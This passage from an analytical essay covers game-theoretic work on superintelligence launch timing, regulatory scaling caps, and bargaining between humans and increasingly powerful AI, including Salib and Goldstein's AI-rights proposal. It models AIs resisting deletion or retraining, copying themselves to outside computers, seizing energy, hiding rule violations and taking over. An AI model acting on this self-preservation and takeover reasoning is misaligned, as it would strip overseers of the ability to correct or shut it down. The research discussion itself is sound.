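Another LessWrong objection starts from a footnote in which Bostrom says the risk can also be read as the expected fraction of people who die. On that reading, a 97 percent chance that everyone dies is equivalent to certainly killing 97 percent of people so that the rest can live for 1,400 years. Most people would find the second deal monstrous, even though it leaves survivors who could have children. Bostrom answered that 97 percent is only the risk below which launching raises life expectancy, not an acceptable level of risk, and that people may object to the second deal because its outcomes are so unequal. His answer is fair, but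 it means that the simplest model isn't enough to decide whether to launch.

Critics also pointed out that some outcomes could be worse than death, that a small elite might keep the long lives for itself, and that medicine might extend life without superintelligence. Bostrom does model a fall in ordinary death rates, which means people lose less by waiting, but he doesn't estimate how likely that fall is. In the simple formula, doubling people's remaining life expectancy to 80 years extends the wait from 9.4 to 15.3 years.

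### Many decision-makers

The formula assumes a single decision-maker acting for the average person, but the best time to launch differs from person to person. With a 50 percent risk that falls 10 percent a year, someone who expects to live another 10 years should want to wait about 4 months, and someone who expects another 60 should want to wait almost 13 years. Bostrom thinks that giving priority to the worst off would shorten the wait, since the old, the sick and the poor have less to lose. Haggstrom thinks that requiring everyone's consent would amount to a ban, but that a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone launches superintelligence.

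If rival developers decide when to launch, they may not wait. Suppose two developers take turns each month to launch or wait, and both know that one of them will launch after 9.4 years at the latest. A success is worth 1 percent more to whoever launches first. In the month before the deadline, waiting would raise the chance of success by only about 0.2 percent in relative terms, so the developer whose turn it is launches to get the extra 1 percent. The other foresees this and launches a month earlier. The same reasoning applies to each earlier month, back to the first, when waiting would raise the chance by a little under 0.9 percent, still less than the bonus. The first developer therefore launches immediately, at a 50 percent risk of failure, though both would have done better to wait.

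Bostrom acknowledges that nobody controls the launch date and that his models don't by themselves support any policy. He finds a pause by a leading developer relatively attractive because it needs no new enforcement agency and ends when a rival catches up, but he notes that leads are currently only a few months. He worries that government bans could push work into secret or military programs, or let computing power build up until AI advances in a sudden leap. One commenter replied that many of his worries are about pauses that fail, which is a reason to design pauses well rather than to go faster.

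Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, study a regulator facing a single developer who cares relatively more about a technology's gains and less about its harms than the regulator does. The developer chooses how far to scale up the technology and can't undo that scaling. Both learn about its dangers from scaling and from waiting, but the developer may learn more.

For example, suppose the next step is worth 10 to both society and the developer if the technology is safe, but −30 to society and −5 to the developer if it is dangerous. Society should stop if the chance of danger is above 25 percent, but the developer stops only above 67 percent. Between those figures, the regulator needs to hold the developer back. But if the developer slows down by choice, it must have learned something bad enough that society would want it to slow down too.

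The regulator can use this difference by capping the scale of the technology at each date. It sets the cap at the level it would choose if it controlled the technology, given only what it knows, and adjusts the cap as it learns more. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that no other rule gives society a better guarantee in the worst case, whatever the developer privately learns and however much its aims differ within the limits of the model. Several rules may achieve this guarantee, but when the technology has a finite number of possible levels, backward induction shows that the adaptive cap is the only one the regulator would never want to replace later. The cap therefore doesn't depend on a threat that the regulator would rather not carry out. However, it requires a regulator who can enforce it completely, and the model doesn't include a second developer in another country.

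### Putting it off forever

If nobody forces the date, people might instead keep postponing the launch. A commenter on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* asked whether people who reran the model every year would ever launch, since the best wait might be three years today and still three years next year. Under the simple formula, the remaining wait gets shorter as time passes, because the risk keeps falling while the level of risk at which to launch stays the same. After three years of a 9.4-year wait, 6.4 years remain.

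Bostrom describes two ways postponement could still become endless. The first is procrastination, with people thinking "not today" each time a launch date arrives, like a swimmer who has resolved to get into cold water but keeps putting it off. The second is turnover among the people in charge, which could cause endless delay even if nobody's preferences change. If those people are always fairly young and healthy, each group may prefer to wait for decades, and by then a new group with the same preference will have replaced it.

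He expects competition to prevent this in most cases, so he worries more about cases where a single dominant developer or an international body can choose the date freely. His test model can't show the problem because it has a final date to work backward from. Similarly, the naive person in the section on procrastination might never have written her report if there had been no fourth Saturday.

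## Bargaining with an AI that is growing more powerful

People who launch an AI that keeps improving may later have to bargain with it from a weaker position. If its goals conflict with theirs, they may prefer to fight while they can still win, even though some peaceful division would leave both sides better off. Political scientists call this a commitment problem and developed the theory to explain wars between states.

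### Why people might attack first

Fighting destroys part of what the two sides are fighting over, so there should be a way to divide the whole that gives each side more than it can expect from a war. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist explanations for war*, showed that such settlements exist under very broad conditions and asked why rational leaders fail to reach them. One answer is that each side hides its strength, and another is that neither can trust the other to keep an agreement. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, focused on the second answer by studying cases in which neither side hides anything.

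Suppose humans and an AI have 1 unit of resources to divide now and another unit later. The humans would win a fight with probability 0.8 now but only 0.3 later, and the winner takes everything from then on. Fighting reduces each side's payoff by 0.1 for every period that remains, so a fight now reduces it by 0.2. In the later period, the AI makes an offer, and the humans either accept it or fight.

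We start with the later period, when a fight is worth 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 to the humans, so the AI offers them 0.2 and keeps 0.8. In the first period, the AI can give them at most the whole unit, so peace is worth at most 1 + 0.2 = 1.2 to them. Fighting in the first period is worth 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 = 1.4, so they fight.

| | Humans get | AI gets |
|---|---|---|
| Humans fight now | 1.4 | 0.2 |
| Humans take 1 now and 0.2 later | 1.2 | 0.8 |
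| Humans take 1 now and 0.5 later | 1.5 | 0.5 |

Both sides prefer the last row to a fight, and a binding promise of 0.5 would prevent one. But in the later period, the AI can gain 0.3 by breaking that promise and offering 0.2. Powell writes that if the shift in power is large and fast enough, the once-weak side is "certain to want to renege".

The AI has no reason to start this fight. Monteiro and Debs (2018), in *An Economic Theory of War*, point out that in Fearon's and Powell's models the rising side wants to keep the peace so that its power can grow. People can therefore infer little about what an AI will do later from its peaceful behaviour while it is weak.

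A smaller shift in power would not cause a fight. If the humans would still win with probability 0.6 later, the AI would have to offer them 0.5 then, and peace could be worth 1.5 to them in total. In this example, they fight only if their later chance of winning is below 0.5. With more periods to come, a much smaller shift can cause a fight. If the humans' chance falls once and then stays at the lower level for n periods, they fight now when n times the fall is more than 0.3. With ten later periods, a fall from 0.8 to 0.76 would be enough. The humans' losses add up over every later period, but the AI can give up only one unit today. The AI could make up for those losses only by handing over something lasting at the start.

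Better information doesn't solve the problem. Powell notes that Britain went to war in 1939 after becoming more certain that it faced an opponent it was unwilling to satisfy. Reliable tests of an AI's progress could similarly convince people that their advantage is about to end.

Simon Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* applies both of Fearon's explanations to AI. An AI's capabilities are hard to measure and may increase suddenly. Goldstein suggests measuring them better and limiting their growth, but only the limit addresses the commitment problem. In the example, the limit would have to keep the humans' later chance of winning above 0.5.

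Two countries could face the same problem. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* argues that the risk of pre-emptive war is significant when one state comes close to building superintelligence.

### An AI that expects its owner to replace it

Sometimes the AI is the side with less time. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, point out that software companies routinely retire old versions. A model whose goals overlap 40 percent with a company's is much less useful to it than a replacement whose goals overlap 80 percent. Under current law, the company may delete or retrain the first model whenever it likes, and the authorities would help if the model resisted. A model that has its own goals and foresees this has to act soon or give up on those goals.

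Suppose such a model could win a fight with probability 0.3 now, perhaps by copying itself to computers its owner doesn't control. Once its owner replaces it, it will have no chance of winning and no share of anything. With two periods at stake and the same losses from fighting as before, a fight is worth 0.3 × 2 − 0.2 = 0.4 to the model, so it will fight if obeying brings it nothing.

People could prevent this by giving the model a little over 0.4 immediately. They would keep nearly 1.6, compared with 0.7 × 2 − 0.2 = 1.2 from a fight. But with ten periods at stake, fighting is worth 2 to the model, which is more than all there is to divide today. People would then have to promise it part of what comes later, when it could no longer do anything if they broke the promise.

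The company may also refuse a bargain that would be good for people in general. Salib and Goldstein note that the company gets the whole benefit of replacing the model, while much of the risk falls on everyone else.

### Paying an AI to cooperate

In *Making deals with early schemers* (2025), Julian Stastny, Olli Järviniemi and Buck Shlegeris propose paying AIs in roughly this position, which have goals of their own but probably can't take over. In return, such an AI might admit its goals or do honest work on safety.

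Bargaining is difficult because people would usually pay the AI after it had helped them. Suppose the help is worth 10 to them, giving it leaves the AI worse off by 1, and they promise the AI a payment of 3. If both sides keep the deal, people gain 7 and the AI gains 2. But once people have the help, paying would leave them worse off by 3 and get them nothing more. An AI that expects them to break the promise refuses, just as the driver refused to rescue Parfit's hitchhiker. It should accept only if it thinks the probability that they will pay is above one third.

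People have a better reason to keep their promises to an AI if they will want help again. Suppose AIs stop cooperating after one broken promise, and people gain 7 from each deal if they keep their promise or 10 if they break it. Keeping every promise is better for people if the chance of another deal after each one is above 30 percent. As in the chain-store game, this incentive disappears if everyone knows which deal is the last. An AI might guess that the last deal is the one that helps people build a replacement with exactly the goals they want.

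A record of kept promises would make later promises easier to believe, if AIs could check the record. Checking it may be hard, because a developer controls much of what its models read. If a model has learned that researchers often test models with invented situations, it has reason to suspect that an offer, or the record behind it, is another test.

Developers have made a few real promises. In November 2025 Anthropic committed to keeping the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of every model it releases publicly for at least as long as the company exists. It also said it would interview models about their preferences before retiring them, but didn't promise to act on those preferences. Storing weights is cheap, so the first promise is easy to believe. Keeping the weights makes retirement reversible, but a stored copy that nobody runs does little to advance any goals the model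 has in the world.

Earlier that year, Ryan Greenblatt and Kyle Fish offered a Claude model a way to object to its training, along with money for causes it cared about, and later donated money as it had asked. They kept their promise, but it was a small one, so it doesn't show whether people would keep a promise that required them to give up a large share of something valuable.

### Protection against deletion

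Salib and Goldstein ask whether the law could make larger promises believable. They model humans and AIs as two players that can each attack the other or leave it alone. An attack means trying to disempower the other side permanently, so shutting down or retraining an AI counts as an attack.

| | AI attacks | AI leaves humans alone |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans attack** | 1,000 each | Humans 5,000, AI 0 |
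| **Humans leave AI alone** | Humans 0, AI 5,000 | 3,000 each |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, so both attack and get 1,000.

Threatening to punish the AI wouldn't help, because it already expects people to shut it down. A more promising idea is to give it a legal right against deletion while letting its owner keep it working mostly for human purposes. In Salib and Goldstein's example, an AI that accepts this arrangement gets a payoff of 1,500, compared with 1,000 from mutual conflict, and the humans get 3,500, compared with 3,000 if they left it alone.

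However, a modest change to the numbers can make this impossible. Suppose attacking a peaceful opponent brings 3,999 instead of 5,000. To stop the AI from attacking, the humans have to leave it with more than 1,000, so they get less than 2,999 themselves. They would rather not interfere with the AI and get 3,000, but an AI that expected this would attack to get 3,999. So no amount of protection works, even though attacking has become less profitable.

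The humans might not keep the promise either. The AI's gains from this kind of protection come out of their share, so they would be tempted to withdraw it once they felt safe. If they expected the AI to grow stronger, they would also have a reason to attack early, as in the two-period example. An AI that expects to lose its protection has the same incentives as in the original game.

### Many small trades

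An agreement not to attack would have the same weakness, because there might be no court left to enforce it after a successful attack. Salib and Goldstein propose instead that AIs be able to make ordinary contracts, own property and sue people who harm them, as corporations can. An AI might then design a vaccine in exchange for computing time. A court can enforce a deal of that size, and each deal leaves both sides better off.

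In their model, every trade is worth 3 to each side, and the two sides can keep trading until one attacks. An attack on a peaceful opponent is still worth 5,000. After 1,667 trades each side has earned 5,001, more than it could have gained by attacking.

Salib and Goldstein say that valuing later trades less would generally just mean that more trades are needed. But if the discount is too large, no number is enough. Suppose each trade is followed by a fixed chance that trading stops for some other reason, such as a change of government. The expected total is 3 divided by that chance, which exceeds 5,000 only if the chance is below 0.06 percent. With one trade a day, that limit is equivalent to a chance of about 20 percent a year that trading stops. If trades were larger or more frequent, the total could exceed 5,000 even with a higher yearly chance.

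Each side also needs to trust the other, because if one is going to attack, the other is better off attacking too. How much trust they need depends on how much they expect to gain from trade.

| Each side's total from trade | Trade is better if the chance that the other attacks is below |
|---|---|
| 5,001 | 0.1% |
| 6,000 | 50% |
| 10,000 | 83% |

So trade does almost nothing to keep the peace if it is only slightly more valuable than an attack. Salib and Goldstein recognise that mutual attack remains an equilibrium. They suggest that people could build trust by granting AIs rights early, while AIs are still weak enough that their owners could take the value of their work. Giving up that value would show that people meant to cooperate, because they would be losing something they could have kept.

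The result also depends on how the game ends. Salib and Goldstein say that cooperation requires trade with no fixed last round. Yet in their appendix, they solve a three-round version by backward induction and still find cooperation, which seems to conflict with the unravelling in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In this version, each round of trade adds 4 to each side's total, so three rounds give each side 12. Attacking a peaceful opponent gives a total of 10, whichever round it happens in. A player who attacks in the third round therefore loses the 8 it has already earned and ends up with 10 instead of 12.

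That is reasonable if a war puts at risk everything the two sides have built up. But suppose the attacker keeps its 8 and gains another 10. Attacking in the last round then gives it 18 instead of 12, so both sides attack. Knowing this, both attack in the second round, and by the same reasoning in the first, where each gets 2. So whether the two sides can trade when they know which round is last depends on how much of its past earnings an attacker would lose.

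Salib and Goldstein argue that trade also avoids the danger of a declining power attacking a rising one, because it creates new wealth for both. In the two-period example, this depends on when the humans receive that wealth. Suppose peaceful trade adds 0.3 to the amount to divide in the first period. If the humans take all of it, peace is worth 1.3 + 0.2 = 1.5 to them, and they no longer want to fight. If trade adds the 0.3 only in the later period, the AI can keep it all and still offer them only 0.2, so they fight as before.

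Some evidence suggests that trade makes people more peaceful. Salib and Goldstein cite research that found less religious conflict today in Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims had a long history of trading with each other. In a randomized trial, Israelis who received Israeli and Palestinian stocks to trade became more likely to vote for parties that favoured peace. But neither study involved people dealing with a partner whose abilities might soon far exceed their own.

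### When the AI no longer needs people

Trade can keep the peace only if people still have something to offer. Salib and Goldstein argue that they might, even if AIs become better at every kind of work. They give the example of a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour and could do her own taxes in half an hour. That would cost her $500 in lost earnings, so she pays an accountant $300 instead, even though the accountant takes twice as long. Similarly, an AI with the goal of finding as many prime numbers as possible might pay people to maintain its servers, because doing the maintenance itself would take computing time away from the search.

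This works only if people need little of the resource that limits the AI. People can live without advanced chips. But if energy limits the AI, Salib and Goldstein accept that the AI would do better to seize the energy supply than to share it.

The lawyer's example also assumes that she can't seize the accountant's house. It explains why an AI might hire people rather than ignore them, but not why it would hire them rather than take what they have. If people's work is worth 1 to the AI and their land and energy are worth 5, it does better by taking the land and energy than by hiring people, unless it would lose more than 4 in doing so.

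The amount a war would destroy therefore matters as much as the value of trade. In one of Salib and Goldstein's examples, a war would destroy 20 percent of all resources and each side has an even chance of winning. Each can expect 40 percent from fighting, which leaves 20 percent to bargain over. If the AI instead had a 95 percent chance of winning and the war destroyed only 1 percent, it could expect 94 percent, and people could get at most about 6 percent by agreement.

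That might still be plenty for people to live on, and some AIs might settle for much less than they could expect to win. Forethought's *Project Ideas* (2024) discusses AIs that have escaped human control while people still have a reasonable chance of defeating them. It suggests looking for ways to give AIs traits that would make a bargain easier, such as valuing each additional unit of resources less than the last. For example, an AI that valued resources by their square root would value 4 percent of everything as much as a 20 percent chance of getting it all. Such preferences would make an acceptable division easier to find, but the AI could still ask for a new one when it became stronger.

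People could also try to keep war highly damaging. Salib and Goldstein suggest a system that would cripple the production of advanced chips if AIs took over, which would hurt AIs more than people. The system wouldn't have to be certain to work, but AIs would have to believe that people would use it. Making it automatic, like the doomsday machine in *Dr. Strangelove*, could help convince them, but it might then go off by mistake.

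### Is conflict really the default?

The case for contract rights starts from the claim that humans and AIs will otherwise attack each other. That claim comes from payoffs that Salib and Goldstein chose, as they acknowledge, and they mention other games that might describe the situation. They chose the prisoner's dilemma because it fits many conflicts and is the hardest to escape. If attacking a peaceful opponent were worth 2,500 instead of 5,000, each side would prefer to leave a peaceful opponent alone, and peace would be possible without new rights. It seems plausible that an AI would be in this position, at least for a while, if it depended on people to run its power plants and replace its hardware.

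Salib and Goldstein also treat all AIs as one player. They argue that millions of copies of a system with the same goals might act as one, and that the first such system might discourage investment in others. But if there are several independent AIs, each needs a reason not to attack. If ten such AIs each have a 5 percent chance of attacking, the chance that at least one does is about 40 percent. Humans aren't a single player either. A company that promises not to delete its model can't guarantee that a government won't order it to, or that a rival won't build something that makes the model's bargain worthless.

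### Whether rights could make things worse

An AI with property rights could buy computing power, weapons or political influence. Salib and Goldstein think the danger is smaller than it looks. They expect rights to make little difference to AIs that people can easily control, or to AIs so powerful that nothing people do matters. For AIs in between, they consider conflict practically certain without rights, so the worst that rights could do is delay it.

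They acknowledge that a delay could make the eventual conflict more damaging. In the two-period example, people win 80 percent of the time if they fight now, but only 30 percent of the time if they grant rights and a fight comes later. If a fight now is certain without rights, granting them improves people's chance of avoiding defeat only if the probability of a later fight is below about 29 percent. If the chance of a fight without rights were 50 percent, that limit would fall to about 14 percent.

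To keep AIs from gaining too much power, Salib and Goldstein would attach duties to the rights. AIs would need human oversight to improve their own capabilities, could not invest in weapons or political influence, and would have to disclose how they used computing power. They would have no right to privacy or to copy themselves freely. An AI that owned property would have something to lose, so courts could fine it for breaking these rules. These restrictions seem the most useful part of the proposal for the problem Fearon and Powell describe, because they would slow the shift in power that gives people a reason to attack. They depend on people detecting violations, which an AI may be better at hiding than people are at finding.

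Salib and Goldstein would rather see AIs granted rights too early than too late, partly because they expect that people would agree to withdraw those rights if AIs did something frightening enough. But an AI can foresee this, and the more easily people can withdraw its rights, the less reason it has to rely on them. Rights that are hard to withdraw, however, may leave people stuck with a serious mistake. Ordinary law may be a workable compromise, since legislatures can change it, but usually slowly. Whether that delay is long enough to reassure an AI depends on how far ahead it plans.
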